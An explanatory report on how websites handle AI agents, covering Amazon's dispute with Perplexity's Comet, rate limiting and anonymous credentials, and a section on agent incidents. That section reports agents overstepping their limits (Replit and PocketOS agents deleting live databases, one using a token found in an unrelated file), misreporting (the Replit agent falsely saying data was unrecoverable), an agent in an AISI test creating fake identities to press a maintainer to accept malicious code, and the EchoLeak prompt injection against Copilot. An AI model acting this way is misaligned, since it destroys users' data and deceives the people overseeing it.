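Some of the risks are mainly between the customer and the operator. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports on a suit about whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works properly. If it doesn't, Comet's users have a complaint against Perplexity, but that alone would not give Amazon a strong reason to turn them away.

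Disputed purchases are a more direct problem for shops. Suppose Comet orders 50 packs of paper instead of five. The order came from the customer's own computer and account, so Amazon can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake, the customer changed their mind or a thief placed the order. Kaba also complained that Comet may choose a worse price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Customers might blame Amazon for these failures. Banks face a greater risk because they often have to refund payments a customer did not authorise, and it may be unclear whether an agent's mistake counts as unauthorised.

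This is a strong argument for making agents identify themselves and record what their users asked for. It is a weaker argument for refusing agents that already do both, because the record would help settle who should pay.

Advertising is harder to resolve. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon's real reason for objecting might be the advertising income it could lose. Pattison and colleagues answer that people may legally use ad blockers, so lost advertising may not be a good enough reason to block agents. But a website can refuse to show an article to somebody with an ad blocker, and some do. The legality of ad blockers therefore doesn't show that websites must serve people who use them.

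The loss could also put small publishers out of business, which would leave agents with less to read. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents pay small fees for pages, and they would allow restrictions based on cost. A fee would be milder than a ban, but it helps only if agents identify themselves and operators agree to pay. The argument is weaker for a shop, which still makes money when an agent buys something.

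Agents can also put a heavy load on servers. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person with the same request. That figure is hearsay, and much of the load on websites comes from other software. On Cloudflare's network, bots collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users did at their peak. A website that is short of capacity can limit how many pages an agent requests, so load rarely justifies turning away an agent that requests only a few.

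Amazon's broadest argument is that a business should be able to choose its partners. Constantin reports that Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works best for a service that takes orders from its own customers and passes them on, as "Buy with Pro" did. It fits Comet less well, because Comet's users already have Amazon accounts and buy from Amazon directly. Comet might be closer to an assistant whom a diner sends to collect a meal.

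Still, customers hold their accounts under a contract with Amazon. If the contract forbids undisclosed agents, a customer arguably never had a right to use one, and so has no such right to delegate. Pattison and colleagues therefore need to show that the law should override such terms. They point out that the law has long protected screen readers, which also come between a website and its user. Screen readers are a strong example because blind people may have no other way to use a site. The same argument would be stronger for a disabled person who can't shop without an agent than for somebody who uses one to save time.

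A rule that lets websites refuse for any reason also has drawbacks. Goldman observes that website owners need the power to fend off attacks but will claim more of it than they need. Customers would have to check every site's terms before sending an agent there, and could break those terms by accident.

### When the website sells its own agent

In May 2026, Amazon put its own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in its search bar and turned it on by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon was trying to stifle competition so that it could promote its own AI tools and show people more advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). The judges did not rule on whether Amazon had broken competition law, but they wrote that an injunction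 "would impair consumer choice".

An outside agent can compare Amazon's price with other shops' prices and send the customer elsewhere. Amazon has less reason to build an assistant that does this well. If every large shop admitted only its own agent, customers would have to use a different agent in each shop, and none would work only for the customer.

US competition law offers limited help. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues concede that this makes ordinary competition law unpromising, but they see some hope in cases about products redesigned to shut out rivals. In one such case, a court found against C.R. Bard, a medical company that had changed its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer worked with it.

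One test in such cases is whether the conduct would make economic sense if it didn't exclude rivals. Amazon, the company at the centre of the dispute, could probably pass, because even without an assistant of its own it would have a financial reason to keep out agents that ignore advertisements. A shop that earns nothing from advertising and blocks outside agents soon after launching its own might fail.

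Amazon can fairly say that it knows how its own assistant works and can fix it when something goes wrong. That is a reason to ask more of outside agents, but not to refuse them regardless of how they behave. Amazon would also have to apply Hendrickson's rule to its own Buy for Me agent, which shops on other brands' websites. Under that rule, the agent should leave a brand's site if the brand objects.

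Letting each website choose which agents to admit also favours large operators. Meta has made deals for Muse with several big retailers, while a start-up would have to persuade them one at a time. Websites could instead publish conditions that any operator can meet, such as identifying the agent, proving the customer's permission and getting the customer to confirm large purchases. If Amazon published such conditions, outsiders could check whether it held its own assistant to them.

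## How should rate limits count agents?

A website that can't tell agents from people can still limit how much each visitor does. But it has to decide which requests come from the same visitor, and agents make this harder. Even a limiter that works as designed can let one agent in many times or refuse thousands of people at once.

Many rate limiters use a method called a token bucket. The limiter keeps a bucket for each visitor, and every request uses up one token (these are only counters, unrelated to access tokens). When the bucket is empty, the limiter refuses the request. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r, but the bucket never holds more than b. A visitor therefore has at most b tokens at the start of a period, and at most rt more arrive during a time t, so the visitor can make at most

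b + rt

requests. If the bank sets r to one token a second and b to 20, a customer with a full bucket can make 80 requests in the first minute and 60 a minute after that.

The burst size b matters because agents do the same work as people in less time. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) compares a person who makes five clicks, one every ten seconds, with an agent that might make all five requests in one second. If a token arrives every ten seconds, a bucket that holds one token would allow only one of the agent's five requests, while a full bucket of five would allow them all. The larger bucket lets the agent finish sooner, yet over a whole day it allows at most four more requests than the smaller one.

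### What counts as one visitor

The limiter counts requests by a key, such as a network address, an account, a device or an operator. The limit of b + rt requests applies to each key separately, so somebody with n keys can make n(b + rt) requests.

Suppose a forum allows 60 requests a minute per account, with no burst allowance. An agent with 20 throwaway accounts can make 1,200 requests a minute. If the forum instead allows 100 a minute per IP address, and 5,000 people use an agent service with 10 addresses, they share 1,000 requests a minute, or one request per person every five minutes.

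The first limiter fails open and the second fails closed. Both count their keys correctly, but neither checks how many people or agents are behind each key.

A site can raise the limit for addresses it believes many people share. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a site that normally allows 10 requests a second but allows 100 from a VPN's address. To give each of the 5,000 people 100 requests a minute, the forum would have to allow 50,000 per address. One abusive user of the agent service could then use most of that allowance.

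Counting by device helps against an attacker who keeps changing IP addresses. Cloudflare's *Introducing Ephemeral IDs* describes short-lived identifiers that can help link hundreds of fake accounts to one person with one device. These identifiers may work less well for cloud agents, because an operator's agents tend to run on the same hardware and software.

If an agent signs its requests to show who runs it, the site can set one limit for all of that operator's users combined. This protects the site's servers, but one heavy user could exhaust the limit for everyone else. Blocking the operator after an attack would also shut out honest users, such as those ordering pizza in Cloudflare's example.

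A site can also limit requests without a key. If it can serve 100 requests a second and receives 200, it can drop half at random. But if one agent sent 180 of the 200, about 90 of the 100 requests served would still come from that agent.

A good key for a rate limit is shared by few people and hard to get in bulk. Mozilla (2026) argues that a rate limit has to depend on something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. The bank can use the customer's account as the key for payee changes, because opening 20 accounts under false names is difficult. It has no such key for visitors who read the opening hours without logging in.

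### The rate limit trilemma

Cloudflare argues that an access control system can have only two of three properties, and calls this the "rate limit trilemma". The properties are decentralisation, which means no single organisation decides who may take part; anonymity, which means websites can't identify or track visitors; and accountability, which means visitors who misbehave face consequences.

The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. "Log in with" buttons are decentralised and make users accountable, but they reveal users' activity to another company. Cloudflare says that no widely deployed system provides both anonymity and accountability for the same party, and that combining them would probably require rules and someone to enforce them.

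Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, come close. An Apple device gets a limited batch of one-time tokens, which websites can't use to link a person's visits. Mozilla says these tokens have shown that rate limits are effective. But they rely on Apple to vouch for the device, so Apple decides which software is acceptable and the system is centralised, as the trilemma implies.

Still, the trilemma is only a rule of thumb, and whether it holds depends on what "accountable" means. If it means that nobody can exceed a limit, accountability is compatible with anonymity. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for a site to limit each bot's requests without learning which bot sent them. If "accountable" means that the site can find out who misbehaved, anonymity rules it out by definition, so the proposed design can't support a list of banned bots or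 an audit of what a particular bot did.

Decentralisation can weaken even a simple limit. Suppose a site trusts ten organisations to vouch for visitors and allows 100 requests per voucher. Somebody who gets a voucher from each can make 1,000 requests, and the site can't tell that they came from one person. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a bot can collect several credentials if registration is cheap. The site could trust fewer organisations or only strict ones, but that would make the system more centralised.

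A system can therefore have all three properties to some degree, but strengthening one tends to weaken another. Cloudflare seems to accept this, since it calls decentralisation mandatory and still hopes to build a system that is private, open and accountable.

### Anonymous tokens and credentials

Several schemes give a website a better key than an address. Most of them hide who the visitor is.

| | What it proves | What it hides | Who issues it |
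|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass token | The visitor passed an earlier check | Who the visitor is and which visits are theirs | An issuer the site trusts |
| Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) | The visitor is within a fixed number of requests | The same | An issuer that shares a secret key with the site |
| Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) | The visitor has enough credit left | The same, plus the exact balance | An issuer that shares a secret key with the site |
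| Private Access Control Token (PACT) | The visitor is within the site's current limit | The same, plus who vouched for the visitor | An organisation that knows the visitor, then the site or a service it uses |
| Hashed User ID | Requests came through the same account | The username, which Cloudflare doesn't store | Cloudflare |

Privacy Pass has four roles. The client is the visitor's software, and the origin is the website. An attester checks something about the client, such as whether it has solved a puzzle, and an issuer that trusts the attester supplies the tokens. For AI agents, the operator could be the attester. It would require its users to log in and limit each of them to, for example, 100 tokens an hour.

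To get a token, the client picks a random number and scrambles it. The issuer signs the scrambled number, and the client unscrambles the result to get a valid signature on the original number. When the client makes a request, the origin checks the signature and checks that the number hasn't been used before. The issuer never saw the original number, so it can't tell the origin whose token it is. If the forum counted tokens instead of addresses, the 5,000 people who share ten addresses could each have their own limit.

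Privacy Pass is already widely used. Cloudflare handles billions of tokens a day, mostly for services that hide people's network addresses. Mozilla notes that Apple, Chrome and the search engine Kagi also use it, but these systems work partly because a few parties agreed in advance who would issue and accept tokens.

The main weakness of this token scheme is that an issuer can't cancel one user's tokens. If a user starts with 100 tokens and the third request turns out to be an attack, the site can block that request, but the user still has 97 tokens left. Each token also allows only one request, so a busy agent has to keep fetching more.

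ARC reduces how often a client must contact the issuer. The client gets one credential and uses it to produce up to N one-time proofs for each site. These are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent can present several proofs at once, which suits software that opens many pages in parallel.

In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential for 1,000 requests, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 tokens of the quicker Privacy Pass type. But checking each request took 0.74 milliseconds with ARC, compared with 0.057 with the tokens. Issuing and checking for all 1,000 requests would take about 0.74 seconds with ARC and 0.16 with the tokens, so ARC requires fewer trips to the issuer but more server time.

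ARC credentials can't be revoked. Their limit applies to each site separately, so a client with a limit of 100 requests could make 100,000 across 1,000 sites.

ACT lets a site change how it treats a visitor from one request to the next. The visitor's credential holds a balance, and with each request the client proves that the balance is high enough without revealing it. The site subtracts an amount and sends back a new credential. It can subtract more for suspicious requests, or cut the visitor off by not sending a new credential. If the site could see the balance, it could give a visitor an unusual one and recognise it on the next visit.

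The disadvantage for agents is that each request must wait for the credential from the previous one. Cloudflare has built a demonstration in which a pizzeria gives an agent three credits to spend. Both ARC and ACT require the issuer and the website to share a secret key, so credentials from Cloudflare work only on sites behind its network. In April 2026 Cloudflare was still helping to develop both schemes.

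PACT is an attempt to build an open system from these parts. Cloudflare announced it in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Under Mozilla's design, an organisation that already knows the user, called an Anchor, issues an Endorsement. A VPN company could do this for its subscribers. When the user visits a new site, the browser exchanges the Endorsement for a Credential from the site's Moderator, which may be the site itself or a service shared by many sites. This exchange reveals only that one of the Anchors the Moderator trusts vouched for the user. The Moderator can then raise or lower the user's allowance based on their behaviour.

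An agent could carry its user's Credential, so that it gets no more access than the user would. The agent's mistakes would also count against the user. If many sites share a Moderator, an agent that misbehaves on one could reduce its user's allowance on all of them. Alternatively, the agent's operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents, and each Moderator would decide whether to trust it.

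If the Anchor is hidden, the Moderator can't start users with a strong Anchor on a higher allowance, because that would reveal which Anchor they used. Everyone has to start with an allowance that is safe for the weakest Anchor, and reliable visitors have to earn a higher one.

Visitors with no Endorsement would instead solve a CAPTCHA, open an account or log in through another company. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) objects that PACT would break legitimate traffic that has no issuer to vouch for it, including Tor users, archive crawlers and RSS readers, which fetch news feeds automatically. The alternatives would help a Tor user who can solve a CAPTCHA, but they would do little for an RSS reader. The blog also predicts that people will farm tokens in bulk, and warns that the remedy could be to require approved hardware.

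PACT is still a design. Mozilla says many details are unsettled and the system needs a thorough security analysis. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, July 2026) sets out draft protocols for a successor to the design. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has created a mailing list to discuss that work, but the list does not belong to any of its working groups.

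### Hashed User IDs

Cloudflare's Hashed User ID takes the opposite approach by making each account easier to recognise. When somebody logs in to a site, Cloudflare turns their username into a code that stays the same on that site but differs on others. According to Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username itself as part of this service.

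The identifier existed by April 2026, and in November Cloudflare connected it to its new tools for tracking personal agents. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that a site can now act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. If one of the 5,000 people sharing an agent service tried to break into accounts at the bank, the bank could block the accounts involved and leave the other customers' agents alone. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) adds that the site can see which agents have acted for an account before. An unfamiliar agent might therefore be a reason to ask for more proof.

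The identifier doesn't show whether the customer authorised the agent. If a thief is using the account, blocking it also locks out the victim until the bank resolves the problem. A site also has no identifier to count when visitors haven't logged in.

Twenty throwaway accounts still get 20 identifiers. Lee argues that attackers find it much harder to keep creating believable accounts than to change IP addresses, especially if the site checks for disposable email. That is plausible, but it depends on how carefully the site checks new accounts, and a bank checks them far more carefully than most forums do.

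Few sites can use the identifier so far. Cloudflare's technical documentation page *Account Abuse Protection* describes it as an early-access feature for customers on the company's enterprise bot-management plan, who have to switch it on.

### Could optional proofs become compulsory?

Cloudflare itself warns that with anonymous credentials, "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A token that now shows that someone solved a puzzle could later show that they own an approved device or have an Apple or Google account. People with old phones or unusual software would then lose access to sites that required such tokens, even though the tokens never revealed anyone's identity.

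Cloudflare replies that websites already put up worse barriers. They fingerprint people's browsers, demand accounts and block VPNs, often without explaining why. A request for a proof is visible, so a browser can show the user what the site wants and help them refuse. Cloudflare also says that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. If approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works, it says, "we should stop".

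The reply is a good argument for anonymous proofs over fingerprints, but it doesn't show that the test would hold. Cloudflare can't make every website follow it, and the operators of a site under attack would be tempted to accept only the strictest issuers. PACT's design doesn't prevent this. A site learns very little about each visitor, but the site or its Moderator chooses which Anchors to trust and could choose only those that check for an approved phone.

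In 2023, Google abandoned its Web Environment Integrity proposal, which would have let sites check a visitor's browser, operating system and device, but Apple's tokens, which depend on approved hardware, are in use. PACT would be easier to keep open if sites always had to offer another way in, but the fallback would be puzzles, which are getting easier for agents to solve and already shut out some disabled people.

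### When the counts are unavailable

A large site runs on many servers, and one customer's requests may reach several of them, so the servers keep their request counts in a shared store. If they can't reach it, they can't look up how many requests a customer has made.

The site could admit every request until the store is working again, but that removes the limit when an attacker may have caused the failure. It could instead refuse every request, but then a fault in the limiter makes the whole site unavailable.

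As a common compromise, each server keeps its own temporary count. Suppose the normal limit is 60 requests a minute per account and the site has 12 servers. If each server allows 60, an account whose requests reach all 12 can make 720. If each allows 5, the total stays at 60, but a customer whose requests all go to one server gets only 5.

The best local limit depends on how the site divides requests among its servers. If it spreads each account's requests evenly, a limit of 5 per server works well. If it always sends an account's requests to the same server, each server can safely allow the full 60. That is less safe if the site uses a cookie to choose the server, because an attacker can delete the cookie and be sent to a different server.

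Bursts need a limit too. With b set to 20, twelve new buckets that start full would let one account make 240 requests at once. An attacker who could repeatedly take the store offline might get a new burst each time. Starting the temporary buckets nearly empty prevents this, but it slows everyone down for the first few seconds.

Anonymous tokens don't remove the problem, because the site has to remember which tokens visitors have already used. If it loses access to that record and accepts any token with a valid signature, a visitor can use the same token repeatedly. If each of the 12 servers keeps its own record, the visitor could use the token up to 12 times.

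A local limit works well for requests for the bank's opening hours, where a few hundred extra do little harm. It is too loose for an action that should happen only a few times a day. If each customer may change three payees a day, even a local limit of one would allow 12 changes. The bank could instead accept the request but keep the old account number until the store is back and the bank can check the count.

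## What happened when AI agents held their users' full permissions?

A rate limit can slow an agent down, but a single request can do serious damage. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, with one request to the company's hosting provider. The provider carried out the deletion because the request included a valid token.

Several similar incidents became public between July 2025 and July 2026. In most of them, the agent had far more access than its task required, and identifying it as an agent would have helped little. Narrower permissions or a reliable way to undo the action would have helped more, and would also have protected against careless people.

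### Why agents start with everything their users can do

When somebody starts a program on a laptop, the operating system usually runs it under that person's account. The program can then open any file and run any command that the person can. Phones make an app ask before it reads the user's photos, but most desktop systems are built on the assumption that a program does what its user wants.

A coding agent on a developer's laptop can read the code it is supposed to change. Unless somebody has restricted it, it can also read the developer's other projects and any passwords or access tokens saved in a file. Saved tokens are common because automatic scripts need them. A script that updates a website every night has to run without anybody typing a password, so the developer stores a long-lived token where both the script and the agent can find it.

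Many of these are bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use. The service checks only that the token is genuine and covers the requested action, not who sent it.

Office agents usually get their access more openly. When a user connects one to a mailbox or calendar, the service asks the user to approve a list of permissions. But users rarely know what the agent will need. If they approve too little, the agent soon fails at something they asked for, whereas any harm from approving too much comes later.

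An agent that acts with its user's credentials impersonates the user, in the sense that the records show only the user. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent has its own credential that names both the agent and the user and limits what the agent may do.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described how a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, had destroyed the billing records on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to files in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same folder. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

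Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its own authority for somebody else. The access check worked as designed and confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to the folder, but it could not distinguish writing for itself from writing for the user. Hardy's solution was for users to hand over the permission to write to a file along with its name. Users can't hand over a permission they don't have, so the compiler could not have saved the output over the bills.

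AI agents are easier to confuse than compilers. A compiler receives the code and the output file's name separately, but an agent receives both its user's request and a stranger's email as text, and the email may contain something that looks like a request.

EchoLeak was an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search its user's email and documents. The company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could email the user instructions meant for Copilot. If the user later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, it could retrieve the email together with internal files, follow the instructions and put private information into a web address. The user's software would then load that address automatically, sending the information to the attacker without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

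Copilot was Microsoft's own product, so the company didn't need to detect the agent. The attacker couldn't read the user's files but could get Copilot to read them, just as Hardy's user couldn't write to the billing file but could get the compiler to do it.

None of the accidents below involved an attacker. The agents had their users' authority and used it in ways their users hadn't asked for.

### How coding agents deleted live databases

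In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosted the app, and its agent could work directly on the app's database. On 18 July, Lemkin wrote in a post quoted by SFist (2025) that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

SaaStr says the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it to leave everything alone, including eleven times in capital letters. It then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it.

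This was false. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). A Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery, but all the accounts agree that the data was recovered.

The agent could reach the live data because the app used one database for both testing and real use. SaaStr admits it had never considered this possibility. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion "should never be possible" and that Replit had started to separate test and live databases automatically. The agent now works only on the test database by default. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out, though SaaStr doubts this is a true code freeze.

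An AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database using an access token that it had to find for itself. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes giving a routine task to Cursor, a coding tool that was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It then searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to tell Railway, the hosting provider, to delete the storage volume that held the live database, which took nine seconds.

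The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026, although reports of the incident give various dates. Crane wrote that it happened on a Friday afternoon and referred to 23 April as the day before. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing also gives 24 April.

The next morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest.

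On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab also says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data again. PocketOS therefore seems to have had a few days of disruption but lost no data permanently.

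Crane and Railway gave different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the database, so deleting one deleted the other. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Those copies didn't help the rental firms on Saturday morning, because neither they nor Crane knew that a usable one existed.

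Crane, whose token covered the whole account, also complained that every Railway token gave full control of an account and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that it hadn't made the choice obvious to people creating a token.

Each has a point. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit where someone can act but not what they can do there. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted to manage domains, presumably for the live service, and a token limited to the live project could still have deleted the live database. Crane needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else, but Railway offered such specific permissions only for connecting other companies' apps.

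Railway had also given people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through its API took effect immediately. This made some sense when most API requests came from scripts, because a programmer had usually thought about each command in advance. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an earlier action whether or not it is true. The record of the agent's commands is better evidence. It supports Crane's complaint that the rules against destructive commands were only text for the model to follow, since nothing in Railway's system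 enforced them.

In July 2026, SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer could recover only part of the data from backups.

### Confirmations that never came

Some companies and users expect an agent to ask for confirmation before it does anything serious. In two of the incidents, that step either didn't apply or stopped working.

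Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a 13-hour outage in mid-December 2025. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people who said engineers had let Kiro make some changes and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Engineers normally needed a second person to approve such changes, but in this case they didn't.

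In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and "not AI". A role is a named set of permissions that a company can give to a person or a program. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It also said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to live systems.

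The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. The employees said that AI tools had the permissions of the engineers who used them, and Amazon said that this engineer's permissions were broader than expected. Amazon's reply doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It explains why Kiro was able to do so, while the newspaper's sources also describe what Kiro chose to do. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but might not have thought it a sensible repair. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the role, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

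In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence group, lost control of OpenClaw, an agent she was running on a home computer to sort her email. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she had tried it on a small test mailbox before giving it her real one. She told it to confirm with her before acting, but it began rapidly deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

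The likely cause was compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task gets too long, the agent replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Yue's real mailbox was much larger than the test one, and the instruction to ask first was apparently lost in the summary. Yue called this a "rookie mistake".

IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* dates the director's post to 23 February. She doesn't say in the post how many messages the agent deleted or whether she got them back. According to IBTimes UK, the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is unreliable if the agent could lose the new instruction too during its next long task.

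Yue's instruction worked as long as the model had it and followed it. Permissions set in the mail service would still have applied after the summary. If the agent had been allowed to read and label messages but not delete them, it could not have deleted any, even after losing the instruction.

### One agent taken for several people

In the accidents so far, a service treated a user's agent as the user. In a July 2026 test, an agent instead posed as several people who didn't exist.

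The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

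An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GitHub's users could therefore miscount the agents, because one agent could have several accounts and several agents could share an account.

AISI found no real-world harm from the test and warned against reading too much into it. It had given the agents open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding the intended limits. AISI also couldn't be sure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) attributed part of the incident to alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably act as intended.

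Before somebody inserted a backdoor into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, a group of accounts pressed its maintainer to accept help from the developer later blamed for the backdoor. Researchers who studied the case after the backdoor was discovered in 2024 suspect that those accounts were fake too. A label saying "AI agent" on each account might have made the maintainer more suspicious. But it would have been more useful to know whether one party controlled all the accounts, even if that party was human.

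The agent in AISI's test had overly broad internet access. AISI had provided the access so that agents could download tools, and a list of approved download sites might have been enough. A narrower token for a GitHub user wouldn't have stopped the agent, because it didn't borrow anybody's login. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, which Saltzer and Schroeder would describe as moving from a rule of exclusion to a rule of permission.

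### Were the agents or the permissions at fault?

Amazon's defence of Kiro is a version of the common view that these are ordinary access control failures that happened to involve an agent. One way to test this view is to ask what would have changed if the service had detected that an agent was using it, and whether the best remedy would also have protected against a careless person.

| Incident | Access the agent had | Known outcome | Would knowing it was an agent have helped? | What would also have limited a person's mistake? |
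|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, disclosed June 2025 | The user's email and files | Flaw fixed, no customers known to be affected | No, Microsoft ran the agent | Stopping private data from leaving through web links |
| Replit, July 2025 | The app's live database | Data recovered | No, Replit ran the agent | Separate test and live databases |
| Kiro, December 2025 | The engineer's role | 13-hour interruption | Little, engineers had chosen to use it | A narrower role and a second person's approval |
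| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Yue's mailbox | Unknown number of emails deleted | Perhaps, if the mail service limited deletions by agents | A limit on bulk deletion, or an easy way to undo it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the whole hosting account | Disruption for days, data recovered | Perhaps, if Railway refused deletions by agents | A token for domains only, or delayed deletion |
| AISI test, July 2026 | The open internet | Malicious code refused | Somewhat, but knowing who controlled the accounts would have helped more | Careful code review, whoever supports the change |

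The last column supports Amazon's view. People have caused very similar accidents with no AI involved. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, meant to clear a different server but deleted data from the live database, and the company lost about six hours of data. A month later, an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and took too many servers offline, which disrupted a large part of the company's cloud storage service for hours. Amazon then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and stop before too few were left, which would protect the service just as well from an agent.

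The detection column also supports it. In three of the six incidents, the company whose systems were affected had built the agent. Replit could have recognised every command its agent sent, but this was no use until it had a rule about what the agent could do. Railway knew that requests to its API came from software, and it gave them less protection than actions people took by clicking buttons.

A permission that is reasonably safe for a person to hold may be dangerous for an equally careful agent, because the agent may use it far more often. Suppose an engineer runs 10 commands a day that could damage a live system, and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong. The engineer would cause an accident about once every 27 years. An agent with the same error rate that ran 200 such commands a day would cause one about every 16 months. The company would then need to restrict the permission or make its effects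 reversible.

Agents also make mistakes that even careless people rarely make. An engineer who hit a credential problem during a test would be unlikely to search unrelated files for someone's token and use it to delete storage. Few contractors would change a database after eleven written warnings and then tell the client that recovery was impossible. A person reading an email wouldn't normally follow instructions addressed to an office assistant. Abdelwahab similarly says of Railway's customers that results follow requests less closely when an agent acts than when a person types the commands.

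Amazon is right that the broad permissions made the damage possible, but they don't explain why the agents tried something harmful, and Amazon is too quick to dismiss that question. It told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report gives no figures to check this against.

The permissions matter more to a service deciding what to do about unidentified users, because the service controls those permissions. Railway can delay every deletion by 48 hours without working out who sent the request. A special rule for agents would miss any agent that Railway mistook for a script, and the PocketOS agent sent the same kind of request a script would. The delay may be a problem for customers who urgently need to erase leaked personal data, but refusing all deletions would be worse. Railway could reduce the problem by letting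 customers confirm immediate erasure in another way.

Detection would be more useful where the right limit depends on who is asking. A mail service might let a person delete 5,000 old messages at once but ask for confirmation when an agent tries it. If the service couldn't recognise the agent, it could still keep the deleted messages in a bin for a month.

### Why the incidents don't show how often this happens

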